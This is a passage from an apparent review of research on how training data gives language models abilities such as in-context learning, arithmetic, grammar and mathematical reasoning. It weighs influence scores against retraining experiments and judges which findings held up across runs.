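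This doesn't mean that DNA is a better source of in-context learning than text. The prompts looked more like Evo2's training data, long strings of a few letters, than like Qwen3's. Qwen3 did far better with the more familiar digits 0 and 1. Evo2 also combines attention with another type of layer, so the models differ in more than their data. Breslow and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and didn't retrain any model on altered DNA.

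It is still strong evidence that no ordinary document is necessary for this kind of in-context learning, since a model can acquire it without any bilingual glossaries, XML files or paragraphs of prose. The result is less informative about the kind of pattern a corpus needs, because genomes contain many repeated sequences, and Breslow and colleagues accept that DNA and language may share the statistical properties that produce the ability.

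In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) went further and trained models without any natural data. One model wrote short computer programs, and a second model learned to predict their output. Both started from random parameters. The researchers used some natural text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, but never to train the models.

The second model learned to do six tasks from examples in the prompt. It reached almost 100 percent accuracy at reversing a string, at looking up an item paired with another earlier in the prompt, and at a task that involved keeping track of a stack of items. With more examples, it also improved at finding the larger of two numbers, finding the smaller, and adding them. In the addition task, it first copied numbers from the prompt, then its predictions became less confident, and after about four examples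 it began to get part of the sum right. The models were small, with fewer than 25 million parameters, and the tasks were much simpler than translation.

When Cowsik and colleagues instead drew programs at random from the same programming language, the resulting model showed little sign of in-context learning. The random programs could in principle have produced any pattern that the selected ones did, but useful patterns were too rare. The researchers found no program that generated the Fibonacci sequence among 164 million random ones, whereas the program-writing model had produced one by round 512 of its training. A model trained on text from artificial grammars did well at looking up paired items but poorly at most of the other tasks.

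The choice of data therefore determined whether these models acquired the ability within the training they received, although probably no particular program was necessary. The method for choosing programs resembles an attribution score, because it rewarded the first model for programs whose gradients aligned with recent changes in the second model's parameters. A gradient score can thus help assemble a corpus that produces an ability, even when the individual items it selects are replaceable.

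## Retraining and influence experiments on arithmetic, grammar and reasoning

Researchers can generate arithmetic problems as freely as computer programs and mix them with ordinary text. *MathaMAGICal* trained GPT-2-style models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on half web text and half arithmetic. It tested them on 200 problems that involved adding and then multiplying, such as taking 7, adding 45 and multiplying the result by 3. No training problem used this order, but some involved multiplying and then adding, or subtracting and then multiplying, so the new order was a fairly small step. The larger mixed-data model solved all 200 problems a third of the way through training, while models trained only on web text solved none.

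The arithmetic data came in four kinds, each with the same number of tokens. Worked examples showed every step in the format of the test. Verbal procedures described the steps in English, and code traces showed them as lines of a program. Primitive facts were single calculations, such as 88 × 2 = 176, that never used the result of another.

### Scores that hold for 100 steps

The researchers scored blocks of 512 tokens with MAGIC. In a full run of the smaller model, which took 30,518 steps, the quantity that MAGIC carries backwards through training grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent per step. At 0.5 percent, it grows about 1.6-fold over 100 steps but about 10³⁹-fold over 18,000, which is more than a 32-bit floating-point number can hold. In the end, 45 percent of the blocks had no usable score, presumably the earliest ones, because the calculation starts from the end of training.

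Capping the quantity gave every block a score, but the scores barely predicted the effects of removing blocks and retraining. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. With only 12 retrained models per seed, neither figure is reliably different from zero, the chance level.

The scores worked much better over short periods. The researchers restarted the larger model from four checkpoints, at which it solved 0, 17, 89 and 174 of the test problems. They trained it for 100 more steps from each one and scored only the blocks in those steps. To check the scores, they repeated each period 48 times, leaving out a different random 1 percent of the blocks each time. The median LDS was 0.99 at three checkpoints and 0.86 at the checkpoint where the model had just begun to solve problems. In the smaller model, with 256 blocks per step, the scores were less reliable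 over longer periods. The LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400.

These scores explain changes in loss but don't directly explain the later jump in accuracy. Within any one period, loss fell while the number of solved problems hardly changed.

The researchers also tried a simpler method that compares each block's gradient with the test gradient at a single checkpoint. Its LDS was close to zero in most periods and never above 0.21, even though its ranking of arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful looks sensible.

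### Single blocks and kinds of data

A block's score applied only to the run it came from. When the researchers rescored the same blocks with a different batch size, optimizer or damping constant, the correlation between any two rankings was at most 0.09, and rankings from different seeds were no more correlated.

The results were much more consistent for kinds of data. The table shows how common each kind was among the most helpful 5 percent and most harmful 5 percent of blocks, relative to its share of all blocks, when the larger model began to solve problems. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which the researchers started from the same checkpoint, removed 3,200 of 25,600 blocks, trained on the rest for eight epochs and averaged the results over three seeds.

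| Kind of data | Among most helpful blocks | Among most harmful blocks | Problems solved after removal, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64× | 2.43× | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14× | 2.16× | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39× | 1.41× | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21× | 1.23× | 144 |
| Web text | 0.16× | 0.19× | 163 |
| Random blocks | – | – | 148 |

Worked examples and primitive facts were common among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. Individual blocks of these kinds raised or lowered the loss a lot, but their average score was close to zero. Being common among the most helpful blocks is therefore poor evidence that a kind of data helps overall. The four kinds of arithmetic data did rank in the same order by how much removing them hurt the model as by their share of the most helpful blocks, but two rankings of four items match by chance one time in 24.

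The experiment has other weaknesses. Removing one kind of arithmetic text left less arithmetic in the mixture than removing random blocks did, which could explain some of the smaller drops. Removing web text left more arithmetic, so the 15 extra problems the model solved don't show that web text was harmful. Every run also started from a model that had already trained on all four kinds of text, so the experiment tested what the model needed to keep improving.

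The fall to zero without worked examples is the most striking result but also the hardest to interpret, because the test used the same format as those examples. On one set of simple problems, the trained models got up to 99 percent right in a familiar notation and at most 2 percent when the same problems were in English. A model trained further without worked examples might still be able to calculate but no longer give the answer in the required form. The result for primitive facts is better evidence of a contribution to arithmetic itself, since these facts had neither the test's format nor its chained steps, and removing them still lowered the score by 22 problems.

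The text a model saw before its arithmetic training also affected how well it did arithmetic. The researchers trained one small model on code and another on web text, then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The model trained on code solved 130 of the 200 problems, and the one trained on web text solved 26. Attribution scores that cover only the arithmetic phase do not attribute any of this difference to the code. However, the comparison used only one model of each type.

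### Grammar without direct examples

Grammar allows a similar test on natural text, because linguists can specify which sentences are examples of a rule. In *Filtered Corpus Training Shows that Language Models can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) removed every sentence with a given construction from a Wikipedia corpus and trained new models on the rest. They tested the models on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

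One pair was "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" and the same sentence with "don't". To choose correctly, a model must match the verb to "sketch" and ignore "lights". The researchers removed all sentences whose subject contained a phrase like "of lights", which made up 18.5 percent of the corpus. In their illustration, accuracy fell only from 81.3 to 74.2 percent. The effect was generally small for the other constructions too. The models must have learned from indirect evidence, such as sentences with the same kind of phrase in the object.

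*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) also reports that removing direct examples had limited effects, which varied by rule and model type. Neither study identified which of the remaining sentences the models had learned from.

In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) tested possible sources of a model's ability to handle one rare construction, as in "a beautiful five days". The construction is odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Their corpus of 100 million tokens contained 2,448 examples, about 0.02 percent of its utterances. For each test item, the model had to prefer the correct phrase to each of four faulty versions, so guessing would succeed 6.25 percent of the time. Models trained on the full corpus scored about 70 percent, and those trained without any of the examples scored 47 percent,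 averaged over three seeds.

Misra and Mahowald also removed related constructions that treat a plural as a single unit, such as "a few days" and "five miles is a long way to go". On average, this made the unseen phrases 36.5 percent less likely, while removing much more unrelated text had little effect. The related constructions mattered less when the corpus still contained direct examples, as expected if the two kinds of evidence are partly redundant.

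How much each direct example helped also depended on the others. Models learned the construction better from 1,224 examples with varied words than from a similar number that repeated the same few words.

### Finding the indirect evidence

Misra and Mahowald needed a hypothesis about each source before they could test it. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to look for sources without starting from a hypothesis. They trained five models, each with 67 million parameters, on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, varying the initial parameters but keeping the data order the same. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they scored every sentence by its estimated effect on the model's preference for the grammatical member of each pair. They set aside direct examples with filters based on those of Patil and colleagues, then took the 60,000 highest-scoring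 sentences that remained, about 2.5 percent of the corpus.

They then trained new models from scratch without these sentences, keeping the initial parameters and the order of the remaining data the same. They also trained some models without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, and others without the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test according to the search formula BM25. The table gives accuracy on separate test pairs for five of the phenomena.

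| Grammatical sentence or phrase | Faulty version | Random removed | BM25 choices removed | High-influence sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman cleans | The women cleans | 93.1% | 93.0% | 89.9% |
| this mouse | this mice | 94.2% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer | … suffers | 76.5% | 78.2% | 64.2% |
| Only Bill would ever complain | Even Bill … | 83.9% | 82.4% | 42.0% |
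| It's herself who Karen criticized | … who criticized Karen | 50.7% | 58.7% | 6.3% |

Removing the high-influence sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

The damage was also mostly limited to the phenomenon whose evidence was removed. Compared with the original model, removing a phenomenon's own evidence lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's evidence lowered it by 0.3. The exception was closely related rules. Evidence for the rule behind "this mouse" and the rule for phrases with an adjective, such as "these gray books", overlapped by 38 percent, and removing either set lowered accuracy on the other rule by about 8 points.

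For two phenomena, Dai and colleagues also removed only the top 20,000 sentences. This had about 60 percent of the effect of removing 60,000, so the highest-scoring third mattered more than an average third. But 20,000 sentences is still a large group, and the study provides little evidence about the effect of any single sentence.

The largest drops need careful interpretation. A model with no preference between the two sentences would score about 50 percent. After the removal, accuracy was below that for five phenomena, and as low as 4 percent for one, so these models consistently preferred the ungrammatical sentence. The removed sentences were those that most favoured the right answer for whatever reason, so the remaining text may have pushed the model towards the wrong one. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that where a model hadn't learned a rule well, removal may only have shifted its preferences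 about the templates used to write the test. The largest drops did tend to be on rules that the original models knew poorly.

### What the influential sentences had in common

Direct examples made up at most 34 percent of the 60,000 most influential sentences for any phenomenon, and less than 19 percent for all but one. But they formed a majority of the top 100 sentences for four phenomena. They were also more common among influential sentences than in the corpus as a whole, so they mattered, but indirect evidence greatly outnumbered them.

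Some of this indirect evidence was nearly direct. The filter for phrases like "this mouse" matched only nouns on a fixed list, so a sentence with "those products" counted as indirect because "products" was not listed. Other sentences were less closely related to the test. For a rule about matching "themselves" to the right noun, one influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves". The test sentences had a more complicated subject but required the same matching.

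To measure such resemblances, Dai and colleagues split each filter into its structural conditions and counted how many each sentence met. For the 11 phenomena where this was informative, the influential indirect sentences met the conditions between 1.3 and 62 times as often as random sentences, with a median of 4.7. Shared vocabulary was a much weaker sign of influence, and removing the sentences that BM25 selected reduced performance only slightly for most phenomena.

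This check required a lot of computation even for small models. Training 275 models, including the five originals, took about 5,700 hours of GPU time, while computing the influence scores took only 190 hours on less powerful processors.

### Procedures for mathematical reasoning

The best-known study of reasoning used much larger models, which were impractical to retrain. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They sampled 5 million pretraining documents, each 512 tokens long, and estimated every document's influence on answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions involved doing two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a linear equation.

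A document that raised the probability of one slope calculation tended to raise the probability of others with different numbers. The scores of all 5 million documents were correlated across questions that needed the same procedure, but mostly not across factual questions or different types of reasoning. Some of the correlation seemed to come from the layout of the answers. Ruis and colleagues tested whether superficial similarity explained the rest by using questions that mentioned slopes but gave the answer in the prompt. These questions mostly showed no correlation.

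The influential documents also differed in content between factual and reasoning questions. The answer appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of factual questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger. For reasoning questions, the researchers found the answer only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. They did find answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but in documents that ranked lower. Highly ranked documents more often showed how to do the calculation, with a formula or a piece of code. For the larger model, such a document appeared in the top 100 for all 20 slope questions.

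Single documents generally had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, after adjusting for how much information each answer contained. This fits the view that a general ability draws on many interchangeable sources. But for the larger model, the top documents supplied a slightly greater share of the total influence on reasoning than on facts. Ruis and colleagues warn that noise could explain this, since the top document for one reasoning question was unrelated to the question.

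Another possibility is that the sample, which covered only 2.5 billion tokens, missed rare documents on which the models relied heavily. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, especially since the influential documents were relevant and their scores were consistent across questions. That argument is reasonable, but it relies on the same scores.

Retraining experiments checked the scoring method, but only on fine-tuning data. One test used a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 8,000 reading comprehension questions, some of which required counting or subtraction. Removing the 2,000 examples with the highest estimated influence lowered accuracy to 38 percent, compared with 57 percent after random removal, averaged over five runs. The method can therefore find a group of examples that matters in fine-tuning. It remains untested whether a model pretrained without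 documents that explain slopes would be worse at calculating them.

Code was overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful documents for reasoning. Worked examples followed the same pattern in *MathaMAGICal*, where only retraining could show whether a kind of data helped overall. The high scores for code are a good reason to test it by retraining, but on their own they are weak evidence that more code would improve reasoning.

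### Later work on reasoning

In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 17,000 problems with written-out reasoning and used influence functions to estimate the problems' influence on mathematics and code. Hard mathematics problems had high estimated influence on both, while easy code problems had the most estimated influence on code. They therefore replaced easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard code problems with easy ones, and made the opposite changes for comparison.

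| Fine-tuning data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.0% | 6.7% | 77.2% | 33.8% |
| Harder mathematics, easier code | 20.0% | 16.7% | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| Easier mathematics, harder code | 13.0% | 10.0% | 76.4% | 30.0% |

The recommended mixture did best on all four tests, but the evidence is thin. The doubling of the 2024 AIME score was an increase from three problems to six out of 30. Kou and colleagues report no repeat runs with other seeds. The opposite changes also improved both AIME scores, although the influence estimates gave no reason to expect this. The researchers changed mathematics and code together, so their separate effects are unknown.

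A second test supports crediting a feature within the examples. In many of them, the written reasoning reached a correct answer and then tried another approach. Influence estimates suggested that these further attempts helped, although other researchers had considered them wasteful. Fine-tuning without them lowered accuracy from 77.2 to 73.8 percent on MATH500 and from 33.8 to 32.0 percent on LiveCodeBench. The test again lacked a comparison with removing other passages of the same length, so some of the drop could come from having less text.

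Other researchers have tested kinds of data by adding them to training, without scoring individual documents. They use "procedural" data more narrowly than Ruis and colleagues, to mean text generated by explicit algorithms. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training on such data first improved later training on language, code and mathematics. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) finds that different types of procedural data improved different abilities. *Reasoning Core* (2026) compares four collections of generated problems. Each improved reasoning in at least some settings, compared with continued training on ordinary data alone, but the best collection varied with the model and the length of training.

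These experiments are direct evidence that adding a particular kind of data can improve reasoning. But they don't establish that similar text in an ordinary corpus produced a model's existing ability, since the model might have learned it from other data.

### Which effects were repeatable

The table compares these studies with the experiment on induction heads by Chen, Luo and Pan.

| Study | Unit scored | Group changed | Retraining | Repeats | Result |
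|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Luo and Pan | Sequence | Top 10% of sequences in a period | Over the period when the head forms | Four model sizes | Later or weaker induction head |
| Patil and colleagues | None | All sentences with a construction, up to 18.5% | From scratch | Five models on the full corpus | Mostly small losses |
| Misra and Mahowald | None | 2,448 examples of a construction | From scratch | Three seeds | 70% to 47% |
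| Dai and colleagues | Sentence | 60,000 sentences, 2.5% | From scratch | Five initialisations | Median loss 12 points greater than for random removal |
| *MathaMAGICal*, blocks | Block | Random 1% of a 100-step period | From a checkpoint | One main run | LDS 0.86 to 0.99, but rankings specific to the run |
| *MathaMAGICal*, kinds | Kind of data | 12.5% of blocks | From a checkpoint | Three seeds | 0 solved without worked examples, 148 after random removal |
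| Ruis and colleagues | Document | Up to 25% of fine-tuning examples | Fine-tuning only | Five runs | 38%, against 57% after random removal |
| Kou and colleagues | Fine-tuning example | Easy and hard problems exchanged | Fine-tuning only | None reported | AIME 2024 score from 10% to 20% |

None of these studies found a single document with an effect that held across training runs. The low correlations in *MathaMAGICal* don't rule one out, because each ranking came from one run. In *LoRIF*, scores correlated with the effects of single passages averaged over 50 seeds. But a developer who scores documents in one run shouldn't expect the same documents to rank highest in the next.

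The grammar study was more repeatable at the level of groups, and its selection method worked five times. Each time, the researchers chose a group of 60,000 sentences using one model's scores and tested it on a model with the same initial parameters and data order. The study therefore doesn't show that one fixed list would have worked for all five models, although some sentences appeared in all five lists.

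In arithmetic, attributing the ability to kinds of data gave the most consistent results. After the researchers removed worked examples, models of both sizes solved no problems, and the same was true of models that had first trained on code or web text. However, the researchers had defined the four kinds in advance. In a natural corpus, somebody has to decide what counts as a worked example, and if that category combines a useful procedure with a familiar layout, researchers can't tell which of the two the model needed.

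A structural feature is more precise. Misra and Mahowald removed sentences that treat a plural as a single unit, selecting them without any influence score, and found the effect in an average over three seeds. Dai and colleagues found structural resemblances for many more rules, but they selected sentences for removal by score and described the structure afterwards. To test the structure itself, they would have to remove every sentence that has it, including those with low scores, and compare the result with matched random removal. For one rule and five initialisations, that would take ten training runs, or about 230 GPU-hours for models of the size they used.
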